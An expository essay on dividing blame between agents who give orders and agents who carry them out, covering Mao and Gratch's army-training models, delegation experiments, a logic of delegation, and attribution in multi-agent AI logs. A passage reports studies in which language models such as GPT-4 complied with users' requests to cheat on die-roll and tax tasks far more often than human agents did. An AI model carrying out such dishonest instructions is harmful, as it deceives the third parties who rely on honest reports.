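# Blame in chains of command: how multi-agent systems can trace an act to the agent who ordered it

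## The problem: one agent gives the order and another carries it out

An agent is any person or program that can choose and act. In an army platoon, a company or a group of cooperating programs, the agent who decides on an act is often not the one who performs it. When the act turns out badly, somebody has to divide the blame between the agent who gave the order and the agent who followed it. The same is true of credit when the act turns out well. People do this all the time without thinking much about method, but a program needs a method, and the obvious ones soon give wrong answers.

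*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) works through a case from the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a virtual-reality training system. A student plays an army lieutenant, and software controls the soldiers around him. The lieutenant is leading his troop to reinforce another unit, called 1-6, during a peacekeeping mission. On the way, one of his vehicles seriously injures a boy. The boy's mother and a medic are at the scene, a crowd is gathering, and the lieutenant must decide whether to continue or stay and help.

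A lieutenant tells his sergeant to send two squads forward. The sergeant answers, "That is a bad idea, sir," says they should not split their forces, and proposes sending one squad ahead to scout. The lieutenant repeats the order. The sergeant replies, "Against my recommendation, sir," then orders a squad leader named Lopez to send the first and fourth squads to another unit's location. Lopez says, "Yes, sir," and tells the squads to mount up.

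Unit 1-6 gets its reinforcements, which was the point of the mission. But the troop has only four squads, and it is now split and weakened, as the sergeant warned. Who is to blame for that? Lopez set the squads moving because the sergeant told him to, seconds after the sergeant had said aloud that it was a mistake. The lieutenant only talked and did not move any squads himself.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and orders

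An agent physically causes an outcome when its own action produces it. In the plan that Mao and Gratch use for this exercise, the squad leader, Lopez, performs the movement that splits the troop, so Lopez is the physical cause, or *proximate actor*. Responsibility is a further judgment that the agent must answer for the outcome. Mao and Gratch (2005) point out in *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models* that someone can physically cause an event without being responsible for it, or be responsible for an event they did not physically cause.

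A responsible agent deserves blame for a bad outcome and credit for a good one. The 2012 model calculates how much by multiplying the agent's degree of responsibility by how good or bad the outcome was. An officer who is only somewhat responsible for a death may therefore get much more blame than one who is fully responsible for a trivial delay.

Then there is authority. Each action in the plan has a performer and, alongside the performer, an agent with authority over it, whose go-ahead the performer needs. For moving the squads, the performer is the squad leader and the authority is the sergeant. For the larger action of sending two squads, the performer is the sergeant and the authority is the lieutenant. At the top sits the whole task of supporting unit 1-6, where the lieutenant fills both roles. These pairs, linked together, make up the chain of command. Anyone who gives an order in it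 is a *commander* for that order, whatever their rank, and whoever receives the order is a *subordinate*. The sergeant is both within a few seconds. (OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the same phrase for something else in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026): the priority among instructions that its models should apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.)

Only a superior can give an order, as a lieutenant does to a sergeant, but anyone can make a request of anyone, as Mao and Gratch (2003) note in *The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)*. A request shows what the speaker wants, while an order shows what the speaker intends and obliges the hearer to comply.

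Orders and requests are harder to tell apart than they seem, because in the 2012 model a request from a superior also creates an obligation. "Could you send two squads?" binds the sergeant when the lieutenant asks it, but not when another sergeant does. So whoever judges the case can't rely on the transcript alone and must also know who outranks whom.

Coercion, in the sense that matters for blame, requires both an obligation to obey and some reason to think that the subordinate was not already willing. If the sergeant had wanted to send two squads all along, he would have been under the same obligation but would still have acted voluntarily.

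### Two simple rules

The easiest way to assign blame is to put it all on the agent whose own action produced the outcome. This is the *last-actor rule*, which Mao and Gratch call the simple cause model. Under this rule, Lopez in the dialogue gets all the blame for splitting the troop. He also gets all the credit for reinforcing unit 1-6, although his only contribution to that decision was to say "Yes, sir."

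The *top-authority rule*, their simple authority model, instead gives all the blame and credit to the highest authority in the chain, the lieutenant. The sergeant gets none under either rule, although he is the only person in the story who both foresaw the problem and passed the order on.

Both rules are plausible. When nobody has given an order or applied pressure, the agent who acted is usually responsible, and the last-actor rule correctly identifies that agent using only a record of who did what. The top-authority rule rests on the intuition that power in an organisation comes from the top, and it needs only an organisation chart.

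Both rules ignore the conversation that led to the act. Suppose the sergeant had proposed sending two squads and the lieutenant had merely agreed, or the lieutenant had said "support unit 1-6" and left the sergeant to choose how. Most people would want to know which of these happened before blaming anyone, yet in every version the last-actor rule gives Lopez and the top-authority rule gives the lieutenant. Mao and Gratch also object that a fixed rule is insensitive to the social situation. They compared both rules with 27 people's verdicts on four stories about a firing squad, and neither rule matched the verdicts on all four.

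According to Mao and Gratch, writing in 2005, the Mission Rehearsal Exercise had itself used the last-actor rule, substituting physical cause for social cause. A virtual sergeant built that way would blame Lopez for following the sergeant's own order. In 2012 Mao and Gratch wrote that "most current intelligent systems" took this approach. They offered no survey in support, and a remark about the systems of that time is not evidence of how systems assign blame today.

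### Why the army trainer needed an answer

The problem got its name in this setting when Mao and Gratch (2003), in *The Social Credit Assignment Problem*, used "social credit assignment" for singling out individuals to blame or credit for something that several agents did together. Their version of the story has a different ending, in which the trainee has split his forces and has too few people left to help the injured civilian in time. They wanted a method that would avoid "naïve attributions", such as blaming the squad leaders who carried out the orders.

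They were building virtual humans, which explains much of their approach. Anger, guilt and pride all depend on who the person feeling them thinks is responsible, so a virtual sergeant who gets angry at the wrong man is unconvincing.

*Automating After Action Review* (Gratch and Mao, 2003) describes a second use. An after-action review is the discussion that follows a training exercise, in which the participants compare their accounts of what happened and why. A skilled facilitator can find out from a handful of people whether someone was simply following orders, whether they agreed with the orders, and, if they didn't, whether they told their superiors. But some military simulations involved thousands of entities, with decisions at several levels of command, and many of the decision-makers were programs that couldn't explain themselves afterwards. Gratch and Mao hoped that software could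 pick out the decisions that mattered from the record of the exercise, and that the virtual soldiers could join the review and answer questions about whom they blamed and why.

Any such answer comes from a *judging agent*, the person or program that decides who deserves the blame or credit. Judging agents can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake, because they saw different parts of the event, know different things about the people involved, and care about different outcomes. They also can't observe anyone else's thoughts, so a judging agent that concludes the sergeant was unwilling is inferring this from what he said and did, and perhaps from past experience of him.

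### Shaver's sequence and Weiner's looser version

Mao and Gratch wanted to build virtual humans who would blame as people do, so they took their account of blame from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how ordinary people explain behaviour. They drew mainly on the work of Kelly Shaver (1985) and Bernard Weiner (1995).

Shaver describes blame as the end of a series of questions, which Mao and Gratch show as a diagram in their extended 2003 report. A person is to blame for a bad outcome only if they, rather than a force of nature, caused it, they foresaw it, they intended it, they acted voluntarily rather than under coercion, and they have no excuse. These conditions are checked in that order. A person who caused the outcome but fails a later condition carries some responsibility but no blame, and the later the condition they fail, the more responsibility they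 carry.

Lopez caused the split. It is unclear whether he foresaw the harm, since the sergeant was warning the lieutenant and the dialogue doesn't show whether Lopez heard. If he did foresee it, his blame depends on whether he intended it and how free he was to refuse.

The lieutenant's blame is harder to determine, starting with the first question, whether he caused the act. If causing something means physically producing it, he did not, and an account of blame that begins with physical cause leaves out the man who made the decision. The account can include him only if an order counts as a cause, or if asking about coercion redirects attention from the person under pressure to the person applying it. Mao and Gratch rely on the second route. In their reading of the theory, cause and coercion together identify *who* is responsible, while foresight and intention determine *how much*.

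Intention is also hard to judge. The lieutenant knew that the troop would be split, because the sergeant had just told him, but it is unclear whether he intended the split or only accepted it as a consequence of reinforcing unit 1-6. Gratch and Mao illustrate this problem with military planners who want to bomb a weapons factory that has a school inside it. One might say that the planners intend to destroy the factory but not the school. Read strictly, Shaver's series would then clear them of blame for the school, and by the same reasoning it might clear the lieutenant of blame for the split, which seems too lenient in both cases.

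Weiner's version accommodates such cases more easily. He asks where the cause of the event lies and who could control it. Whoever could control it is responsible, whether that is the person who acted or somebody else. Responsibility requires control but not intention, so a person can be responsible for a result they didn't intend, though others will judge them less harshly than if they had meant it. Weiner also doesn't require people to consider the questions in a fixed order.

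On this view, the lieutenant would still be to blame for the split, but less so because he didn't want it. The sergeant is harder to judge because he objected once, proposed something better and then gave in, and his blame depends on how much control he still had. The theory gives no way to measure control, and Mao and Gratch complain that attribution theory in general is too abstract for a program to use directly. Much of their work consists of defining words like "coercion" in terms of what a program can look up in a plan or infer from a conversation.

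They kept Shaver's vocabulary and, following Weiner, dropped the strict order of the questions. They also left out excuses, which matter in a case like the lieutenant's. If the sergeant always gave bad advice, as the 2003 papers imagine, ignoring him would seem much more reasonable, but a model without excuses can't account for that. The model also lacked negligence, which Mao and Gratch credit Melissen (2008) with adding in a later extension.

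### Misassigned by what standard?

A rule *misassigns* blame if its result differs from the correct one, but it isn't obvious what determines the correct result. Mao and Gratch distinguish three standards.

A method does well by the descriptive standard when its verdicts agree with those people reach in everyday life. A normative standard comes from moral theory, which prescribes how people ought to assign blame, and it tests whether verdicts are consistent with general principles such as fairness. The legal standard is what the law holds. Mao and Gratch say that most legal reasoning programs worked from past cases, and counted as successful when they agreed with past decisions, because legal judgments depend heavily on the circumstances of the particular case.

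These standards can conflict. According to Mao and Gratch's summary, Kant held that it is rational to apply the same standards of responsibility to praise and blame, however serious the results. People use different criteria for credit and blame, and their judgments often shift with the severity of the outcome. A program that copied people faithfully would therefore not meet Kant's standard, and many people would think a program that did meet it got cases wrong. Everyday judgments can also differ from a court's, because the two follow different rules.

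Mao and Gratch chose the descriptive standard, which is clearly right for a virtual sergeant because he is supposed to react as a human sergeant would. It is more doubtful for a program whose verdicts have consequences, such as one that decides who gets punished. Mao and Gratch themselves say that people are notoriously biased about their own part in events that bring credit or blame. People's judgments also vary with mood and personality. Agreement with people is evidence that a method has captured how they judge, but it can't show that they judge well.

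The lieutenant's order had a good result, reinforcing unit 1-6, and a bad one, splitting the troop. If he is responsible for both, then under a uniform standard, whatever makes him blameworthy for the split should also make him creditworthy for the reinforcement. But D'Arcy (1963), whom Mao and Gratch cite, argued that the criteria for crediting someone with a benefit are stricter than those for blaming someone for a harm, and experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar asymmetry in what people say. So ordinary people might well blame the lieutenant for the split but give him little credit for the reinforcement. Mao and Gratch's model aims to match people's judgments but uses the same test for credit and blame, which they say a later version might change.

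## What goes wrong when only the last actor is blamed

Under the last-actor rule, a commander can order a harmful act and leave someone else to be punished for it. In an invented example, a commander gains 10 from each harmful act he orders. The judging agent blames the subordinate who carried it out, and the subordinate loses 6. The commander then loses 1 by having to replace him, so he keeps 9 per act and can do the same with the next subordinate.

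Now suppose the judging agent instead penalizes whoever gave the order by 12. The subordinate stays, so the commander doesn't have to replace him. But the commander ends with 10 − 12 = −2, which is worse than if he hadn't given the order.

Raising the subordinate's penalty doesn't have the same effect, because the commander keeps 9 whether that penalty is 6 or 600, as long as somebody still obeys. A higher penalty could still deter the commander if it led subordinates to refuse or to demand payment for the risk. A subordinate who could bargain would want at least 6 to accept a penalty of 6, which would leave the commander with at most 3, and a penalty of 12 would leave him with at most −3. But this works only if the subordinate understands what he is doing, expects to take the blame and is free to refuse, and an order usually removes at least the freedom to refuse.

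Penalising the commander also has a weakness, because someone has to show that he gave the order. If the judging agent blames the subordinate whenever it can't trace the order, the commander gets −2 when it traces the order and 9 when it doesn't. He breaks even on average if it traces 9 orders out of 11, or about 82%. If it traces only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 19 before he can expect to lose by giving the order.

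### Repairing the wrong part and trusting the wrong agent

Much harm comes from mistakes rather than greed, and blaming only the last actor can lead people to fix the wrong part of the system. Suppose an *orchestrator*, a language-model agent that plans a task and gives parts of it to other agents, tells a *worker agent* to delete a customer's account but supplies the wrong account number, and the worker deletes that account. An engineer who follows the last-actor rule replaces the worker with a better model, which will also delete the wrong account when given the wrong number. The fault is in the orchestrator's instruction, but an engineer who blames the worker is unlikely to look there, and a faulty instruction is hard to find in a long log even when someone is looking for it.

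*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A model gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72. A business rule sets the threshold for review at 0.75, so the transaction passes, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, or somebody may have set the threshold too high for that type of transaction. Retraining the model won't help in the second case. Solozobov argues that investigators need a record of the score, the threshold and the reasons for the threshold. Solozobov also argues that investigations will be harder when agents split up a task and delegate the parts, because this scatters the decisions and the evidence. The paper is an analysis without an experiment, so it doesn't measure how often people repair the wrong part.

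The army trainer would have had the same problem. If its review had blamed Lopez for splitting the troop, the obvious fix would have been to reprogram Lopez, and the student playing the lieutenant would have learned nothing.

Blaming only the last actor also distorts reputation when agents choose partners by their records. If a commander assigns ten jobs to ten different subordinates and every job fails because of his orders, each subordinate's record shows a failure and his shows none. Anyone who consults the records will prefer him to any of his subordinates, even though some of them would have worked well for somebody else.

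That effect is inferred from the logic of the rule, not measured, but companies do sell something like it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote an advertisement from the McShane Group, which offers interim managers to companies in trouble. The interim executive makes the unpopular decisions and moves on, so that the permanent leadership can start "untainted". Companies also hire such managers for their expertise, and the two motives are hard to separate in real cases.

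### Who pays when people delegate a choice

Bartling and Fischbacher separated them in a Zurich laboratory, where students made a choice that needed no expertise. Groups of four shared 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs in most versions. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for two players called C. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to choose between the same two splits. Afterwards one of the Cs, picked at random, could spend 1 point to deduct up to 7 points in total from the other players, in any split.

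In the main version, with 144 players, every C said beforehand what he would do in each possible case. When A chose the unfair split himself, the Cs took an average of 4.27 points from him. When A delegated and B chose it, they took an average of 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating cut A's punishment by about 70%, even though A could have guaranteed a fair split.

Each of the other versions changed one thing. In one, A could delegate only to a computerised die with a known 40% chance of picking the unfair split. In another, A could choose the fair split or delegate, but couldn't choose the unfair split himself. A third repeated the main game for ten rounds with changing groups.

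| Version | Points A lost after choosing the unfair split himself | Points A lost after delegating, when the split was unfair | Points B lost in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can delegate to B | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A can delegate to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A can only be fair or delegate | not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Ten rounds, delegation to B | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

So the Cs mostly followed the last-actor rule when the last actor was a person with a free choice. They held A much more responsible for delegating when he used a die, perhaps because there was no other person to blame, but they still took less from him than when he chose the unfair split himself. When A could only get the unfair split through B, the Cs took less from B than in the main version. They took slightly more from A, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

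The As seem to have understood this. When the Cs couldn't punish anyone, 17% of As delegated, compared with 56% in the main version. After punishment, A could expect to earn 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by choosing the fair split and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one. In the ten-round game, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, while the Cs continued to spare A as much as before.

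This is close to the invented commander who keeps 9, but one result doesn't fit the deterrence argument well. With punishment available, 61% of groups ended up with the fair split when A could delegate and 63% when he couldn't. Shifting the blame changed who paid and who profited but hardly changed how often the harm happened. The reason is that about 12 of the 20 or so Bs who received the decision in the main version chose the fair split, knowing that the Cs could punish them if they didn't. The last-actor rule may deter quite well when the last actor is free to choose.

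Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a way to calculate responsibility that helps explain why A was punished so little. They start with how likely an observer thought the bad outcome was before anyone moved. Each player who made it more likely is then responsible in proportion to his share of the total increase. The method assigns no responsibility to chance, and none to anyone for an outcome that didn't happen.

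For the version where A could only be fair or delegate, outsiders guessed on average that 62% of As had delegated and that 39% of the Bs who got the choice had been unfair. The initial probability of an unfair split is therefore 0.62 × 0.39, or about 24%. It rises to 39% when A delegates and to 100% when B picks the unfair split. A caused 15 percentage points of this 76-point rise, so his share is about 20% and B's is about 80%. In the main version, the outsiders thought Bs would choose much as As did, so delegating barely changed the probability and A's share was only 2%.

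This measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for the inequality of the outcome alone and 29% for the unkindness of each player's intention. But the C players punished delegators more harshly than the measure implies. In the main version, A lost about a quarter of the points that the C players took from A and B together, well above 2%.

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for an order. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an observer puts the chance of the troop being split at 20% before the lieutenant speaks and at 95% once he has given the order. The lieutenant has then caused 75 points of the 80-point rise to 100%, or about 94% of it, and the people who obeyed him share the rest. Bartling and Fischbacher didn't test orders. Their A handed over a choice without saying how to make it, so their results don't show that people excuse commanders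 who leave no choice.

### When the person in between has no choice

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, came closer to that case. In his experiment, 64 people played a game in groups of four, each taking every role once. Player A had $10 to split with C. A could split it himself or sell the right to do so to B, at a price A set and B couldn't refuse. B then split the $10 with C but had to keep at least the price he had paid. A fourth player, D, could reduce A's payoff after seeing what had happened.

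If A sold for $10, C got nothing whatever B wanted, just as if A had kept the $10 himself. Yet the Ds took an average of $4.30 from an A who had sold and $5.22 from one who had kept the money directly, so selling left A with an expected $5.70 after punishment instead of $4.78. When A's profit was $9 and B kept nothing for himself, they took $3.59 if A had sold and $4.00 if he had kept the money. The difference disappeared by the time A's profit fell to $7.

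Coffman checked whether the Ds had misunderstood who would end up with what by looking at the 46 people who expected the sale to make things less equal. They too were more lenient towards sellers. But 28 of the 64 people never punished the direct route more harshly than the indirect one.

Selling for $10 reduced A's punishment by about 18%, while delegating in Zurich reduced it by about 70%. That fits the idea that people excuse a commander less when his subordinate had no real choice. The comparison is loose because the two games used different stakes and different people. Coffman's D also couldn't punish B, so we can't tell how much blame B would have attracted.

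The wording and set-up also matter. In Coffman's Taking Game, adding a third party didn't reliably reduce punishment. An A who made $10 lost $4.08 without the third party and $3.67 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and at $9 A lost more with the third party. Coffman also ran a related game with 24 people, in which A could force the intermediary to take money from C and pass it on. But here an A who made $10 this way lost $6.38, compared with $7.67 for one who took the money directly. At profits of $8 or less, there was again no real difference.

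People can also punish the commander and the subordinate together. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott studied decision makers who had a spokesperson announce how they had divided some money. When the division was unfair, the recipients punished both, though the spokesperson had only delivered the news. Any rule that picks a single culprit, including the last-actor rule, would be wrong about that case. Other surveys examine how people divide blame when someone has given an actual order.

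Credit seems to shrink in much the same way. In a separate study, Coffman found that people rewarded charitable giving less when an intermediary was involved. One wording invited people to buy a mosquito net for a pregnant mother in Kenya, and another invited them to give money to a charity so that it could buy one. The same donation bought the same number of nets either way.

### Asking others for what one wouldn't do oneself

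Delegation can change what the commander wants done, even before anyone considers punishment. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher interpret this to mean that the person at the top feels less responsible, while the agent feels he is just carrying out orders.

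In the Zurich experiment, the option to delegate barely changed the share of fair splits when the Cs could punish. When they couldn't, 35% of groups got a fair split without the option and 20% with it, though each version had only about 35 groups. A also couldn't choose B, whereas people who hire an agent can look for one who will do the selfish thing without being asked, and then neither has to feel that the decision was his. The reputation problem also appears here on a small scale, because an agent who shares generously may not get hired again.

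Köbis and colleagues extended this line of work to AI in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which *Nature* published in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the studies. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and reported the result, and higher reports earned more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves.

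More participants arranged for a program to make a false report when they could ask for it less explicitly. Among those who wrote rules saying which number to report for each die roll, about 75% stayed honest. Among those who chose whether to train the program on data from an honest player, an occasional cheat or a player who always reported a six, only about half did. Among those who set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", just 12 to 16% did.

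The dial makes orders hard to trace. A participant who turns it all the way to profit never tells the program to lie, so a judging agent that searches the record for an instruction to cheat will find none. The agent may then conclude that the program cheated on its own initiative and blame only the program, as the last-actor rule would.

The team also had people write free-form instructions and gave them to both human agents and language models. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat fully in the die-roll task, humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, complied 93% of the time. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The pattern held for several other models of the period, but current models are far more capable, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how they would behave. The most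 effective safeguard was a user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in the task, but a person who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to write one.

These studies measured how willing people were to cheat through a machine and didn't test whether blaming the commander would stop them. Still, they weaken the best defence of the last-actor rule. In Zurich, blaming B may have worked because B cared about losing points and could choose to be fair. Human agents who refuse to cheat provide similar restraint. A program that nearly always complies and has nothing to lose provides very little, so the person giving the instructions needs a reason to hold back.

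### Blaming only the person at the top

The top-authority rule at least blames the commander, but it excuses subordinates for their own choices. In Zurich, every A who delegated did the same thing, but some of their Bs then chose 5 points for everyone while others chose 9 for themselves. The rule would give the As all the blame for the unfair splits and all the credit for the fair ones, even though the Bs chose them.

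Blaming a commander for an act nobody ordered also creates bad incentives. Suppose a subordinate gains 5 from a harmful act of this kind, and the judging agent penalizes his commander 12 for it. The subordinate keeps his 5 and has every reason to do it again. The commander can protect himself only by supervising everything or refusing to delegate, even when the subordinate knows the job better.

An order to do one thing also doesn't cover everything a subordinate does while carrying it out. If Lopez, told to move two squads, had driven them through the crowd around the injured boy when there was a clear road beside it, the lieutenant would still have to answer for splitting the troop, but Lopez would have to answer for the route. Most of the people whom Köbis and colleagues asked to cheat fully on someone else's behalf didn't do it, so those who did can hardly say that the instruction left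 them no choice.

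## Recording who could give orders, who gave them and how they were answered

A judging agent that sees only Lopez moving the squads cannot trace the move to the lieutenant. It also needs to know who had authority over the movement, who told whom to do what, and whether the person receiving the order agreed, objected or refused. It needs to know when each of these happened too, because a warning given before an order counts for more than a complaint made afterwards.

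Mao and Gratch use a plan to record which actions the troop can take and who has authority over each one, and a dialogue history to record what people said.

### The plan and the conversation

The plan is a tree of actions with "support unit 1-6" at the top. The troop can do this by sending one squad or two. Nobody can carry out either option directly, so each breaks down into steps that a squad leader can perform, such as moving the squads. Every action has a list of effects, and each effect that somebody cares about gets a number for how good or bad it is.

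Because the plan includes the alternatives, a judging agent can work out which ones an order ruled out. "Support unit 1-6" leaves both options open, while "send two squads" removes one. A list of who moved where would look the same under either order.

The plan names who has authority over each action, which is more specific than rank. A captain from another unit outranks the sergeant, but the plan gives him no authority over the sergeant's squads. If he tells the sergeant to send two squads anyway and the sergeant complies, Mao and Gratch's rules about orders would put the sergeant under an obligation to him, because those rules depend on rank. But their procedure for moving blame up the chain checks only the authority named in the plan, so it would never reach the captain unless somebody had added him. The plan can name more than one authority for an action, but someone has to know about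 them beforehand.

For the dialogue history, Mao and Gratch classify each remark as one of six speech acts: inform, request, order, accept, reject or counter-propose. Each entry gives the speaker, the content and the time, and usually the hearer. They record the argument about the squads as seven entries.

| Time | Speech act | What a judging agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lieutenant orders the sergeant to send two squads | The lieutenant intends this, and the sergeant has an obligation to do it |
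| 2 | The sergeant informs him that it will split the troop | Both of them know this |
| 3 | The sergeant counter-proposes sending one squad | Both know there is an alternative; the sergeant wants it and doesn't intend to send two |
| 4 | The lieutenant repeats the order | He doesn't intend to send just one |
| 5 | The sergeant accepts | He complied after objecting |
| 6 | The sergeant orders Lopez to move two squads | The sergeant now intends the movement, and Lopez has an obligation to carry it out |
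| 7 | Lopez accepts | He complied, but nothing shows whether he was willing |

The sergeant doesn't intend to send two squads at time 3 but intends Lopez to move them at time 6. Without the times, a program might treat these intentions as a contradiction and miss that the sergeant gave in. If the entry at time 3 were missing, the lieutenant's second order would look like simple repetition, and there would be no evidence that he had turned down a safer option. The two acceptances are also evidence of coercion, though establishing coercion takes further inference.

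These inferences assume that people take in what others tell them. In one of Mao and Gratch's experiments, 30 people read about a company chairman who orders a program that will harm the environment, after his vice president has told him about a harmless alternative. Nine said the chairman didn't know about the alternative. Most of the nine pointed to a later line in the story, and Mao and Gratch concluded that they were looking for a sign that he had taken the information in. The same doubt applies to software agents, because a warning may arrive after the receiving agent has acted, or may be left out of the text given to its model. A log should therefore show both when a message was sent and when it entered the receiving agent's input.

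Mao and Gratch also assume that speakers are truthful. That assumption becomes less safe once people know that someone will use the record to assign blame. A sergeant could protect himself by saying "Against my recommendation, sir" after every order, and a lieutenant could do the same by phrasing his orders as questions.

### What a request or an order shows

Mao and Gratch use four rules to distinguish a request from an order. A request shows what the speaker wants (D3), and it also creates an obligation if the speaker is a superior (D4). An order shows what the speaker intends (D5) and creates an obligation (D6).

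All four conclusions hold only while nothing contradicts them. If the lieutenant had cancelled his order before the sergeant spoke to Lopez, the sergeant would no longer have had an obligation to send two squads. Each obligation also includes the name of the agent who created it. The sergeant created Lopez's obligation and the lieutenant created the sergeant's, so a judging agent can trace the orders upwards without guessing.

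Rule D4 checks the speaker's rank, but D6 doesn't, because in this model only a superior can successfully give an order. So someone must check the rank before labelling a remark as an order. If another sergeant shouts "Send two squads!" and a program labels this an order because it sounds like one, D6 will produce an obligation that never existed. Labelling a doubtful remark as a request is safer, because if the speaker turns out to be a superior, D4 will still produce the obligation, and the judging agent will lose only the stronger conclusion about what the speaker intended.

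### Ordering an act and ordering a result

An order to a sergeant can specify an act, such as "send two squads", or a goal, such as "support unit 1-6", which leaves the method to him. Norman and Reed (2009) built a formal language around this difference in *A Logic of Delegation*, using T for responsibility for carrying out an act and S for responsibility for bringing about a state of affairs. Neither requires the responsible agent to do the work in person, and an agent responsible for an act can meet that responsibility by ordering someone else to do it.

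To describe delegation, they put one kind of responsibility inside the other. With names in place of their symbols, the lieutenant's order, once it has taken effect, becomes:

S(lieutenant, T(sergeant, send two squads))

This means that the lieutenant is responsible for the sergeant being responsible for sending two squads. Two conclusions follow from it:

T(sergeant, send two squads)

T(lieutenant, send two squads)

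The sergeant is responsible because, in this logic, an agent can be responsible only for a state of affairs that holds. The lieutenant is responsible because of an axiom that Norman and Reed took from the logician Brian Chellas. Chellas based it on the legal maxim that, roughly, whoever acts through another has acted himself. So delegating makes the sergeant responsible without releasing the lieutenant. However, the logic doesn't measure degrees of responsibility, so it can't show which of them deserves more blame.

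An order for a result has the same effect, with S in place of T. If the lieutenant orders the sergeant to get unit 1-6 supported, and he does, both are responsible for the support. But the formula doesn't make the lieutenant responsible for the sergeant's choice to send two squads. A judging agent therefore needs the wording of the order. Similarly, an orchestrator can order a worker agent to perform an act ("delete account 4417") or to achieve a result ("sort out the duplicate accounts"). A log that records both as "task assigned" doesn't show which decisions were the orchestrator's and which were the worker's.

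Even an order for a specific act doesn't determine who is responsible for its results. Norman and Reed deliberately left the link between acts and results undefined because it depends on how the world works, and they assigned it to a separate part of the program that reasons about causes. Under their logic, the lieutenant is responsible for sending two squads, but it can't be used to show that he is responsible for splitting the troop.

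They were also cautious about acts that only make a later harm possible. In their example, a mental health consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. One axiom they considered makes the consultant responsible for creating the possibility, and a stronger one could make him directly responsible for the murders. They argued that the stronger axiom would be unreasonable in many social systems, since people might accuse the consultant of negligence but would hardly call him a murderer. Whether he was negligent would depend partly on what he knew when he released the patient. An orchestrator that gives a worker agent access to a customer database also makes later harm possible, so a judging agent would need to check what information the orchestrator had about that worker when it granted the access.

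Orders also change as they move down an organisation. Norman and Reed imagine a chief executive who tells her heads of department to cut costs by 10%. When a head of department instructs her own staff, Norman and Reed count this as a new order motivated by the first, since the head isn't merely passing on what the executive said. The record should keep both orders and the connection between them. If it contained only the executive's order, a head who met the target by cancelling safety inspections could claim that the decision came from above.

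The record of an order to a group needs to list the agents addressed and show whether all of them had to act or only one. If Alice and John are told that at least one of them must prepare a presentation, and neither does, each can say that the other should have done it. Norman and Reed address this by making each agent responsible for ensuring that at least one of them does the work. An orchestrator that sends the same instruction to five workers creates the same problem.

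### When the log leaves out the instruction

Software agents exchange instructions as messages, so a system could save them all, but many systems don't. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log contains the call but not the delegation, so an investigator can see which agent made the call but not why.

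They propose two measures of how much someone can learn about responsibility from a log. Every action has a true chain of responsibility, from whoever performed it back to whoever started the task. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of relevant actions for which someone can recover the whole chain from the log. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of agents recovered per action, counting back from the performer and stopping at the first gap.

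Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to close a duplicate account. The orchestrator looks up the account number and tells a worker to delete that account. The worker deletes it with a tool call, which is a request to another program. The log contains the lookup, with the name of the user who asked for it, and the worker's tool call, but not the orchestrator's instruction.

| Action | True chain | Chain recovered from the log | Agents recovered |
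|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator looks up the account | Orchestrator, user | Orchestrator, user | 2 |
| Orchestrator instructs the worker | Orchestrator, user | None | 0 |
| Worker deletes the account | Worker, orchestrator, user | Worker | 1 |

Only one of the three chains is complete, so attribution completeness is about 33%. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1. If the log had included the instruction, completeness would have been 100% and depth (2 + 2 + 3) / 3, or about 2.3.

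Nian and colleagues count delegation among the relevant actions, so the instruction missing from the log lowers both scores. Counting only the two logged actions would give a completeness of 50% and a depth of 1.5, which would make the system seem better because it had left out the instruction.

Adding the user's name to the entry for the deletion wouldn't raise either score, because the entry would still leave out the orchestrator between the worker and the user. It could also mislead a judging agent into blaming the user, who may have asked for something reasonable.

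Depth is hard to interpret without completeness. An average depth of 1 could mean that every agent acted on its own initiative and the log correctly records this, or that every chain breaks after the first agent. Nian and colleagues require a minimum level of completeness before they call a system auditable, but they use depth only as a diagnostic.

Both measures also depend on knowing the true chains. A tester can set up the chains and check how many the log preserves, but someone investigating a real accident doesn't have them to compare against. Without the instruction, this log would look the same if the worker had decided by itself to delete the account. Blaming the worker by default would bring back the last-actor rule, along with the commander's incentive to give untraceable orders.

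"Undecided" is a better answer here. Nian and colleagues allow that answer in checks of whether an agent followed a policy. They prove that if every relevant log entry omits a fact needed for the check, nobody can decide the question from the log. A judging agent has the same difficulty when the log never records who issued the instructions, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

Even 100% completeness gives only a list of names, without showing whether the orchestrator ordered the deletion or just suggested it, or whether the worker objected. Nian and colleagues use a separate measure, record fidelity, for how much of the necessary detail survives in each entry. They don't specify which details are necessary, but Mao and Gratch's six speech acts would be a sensible place to start.

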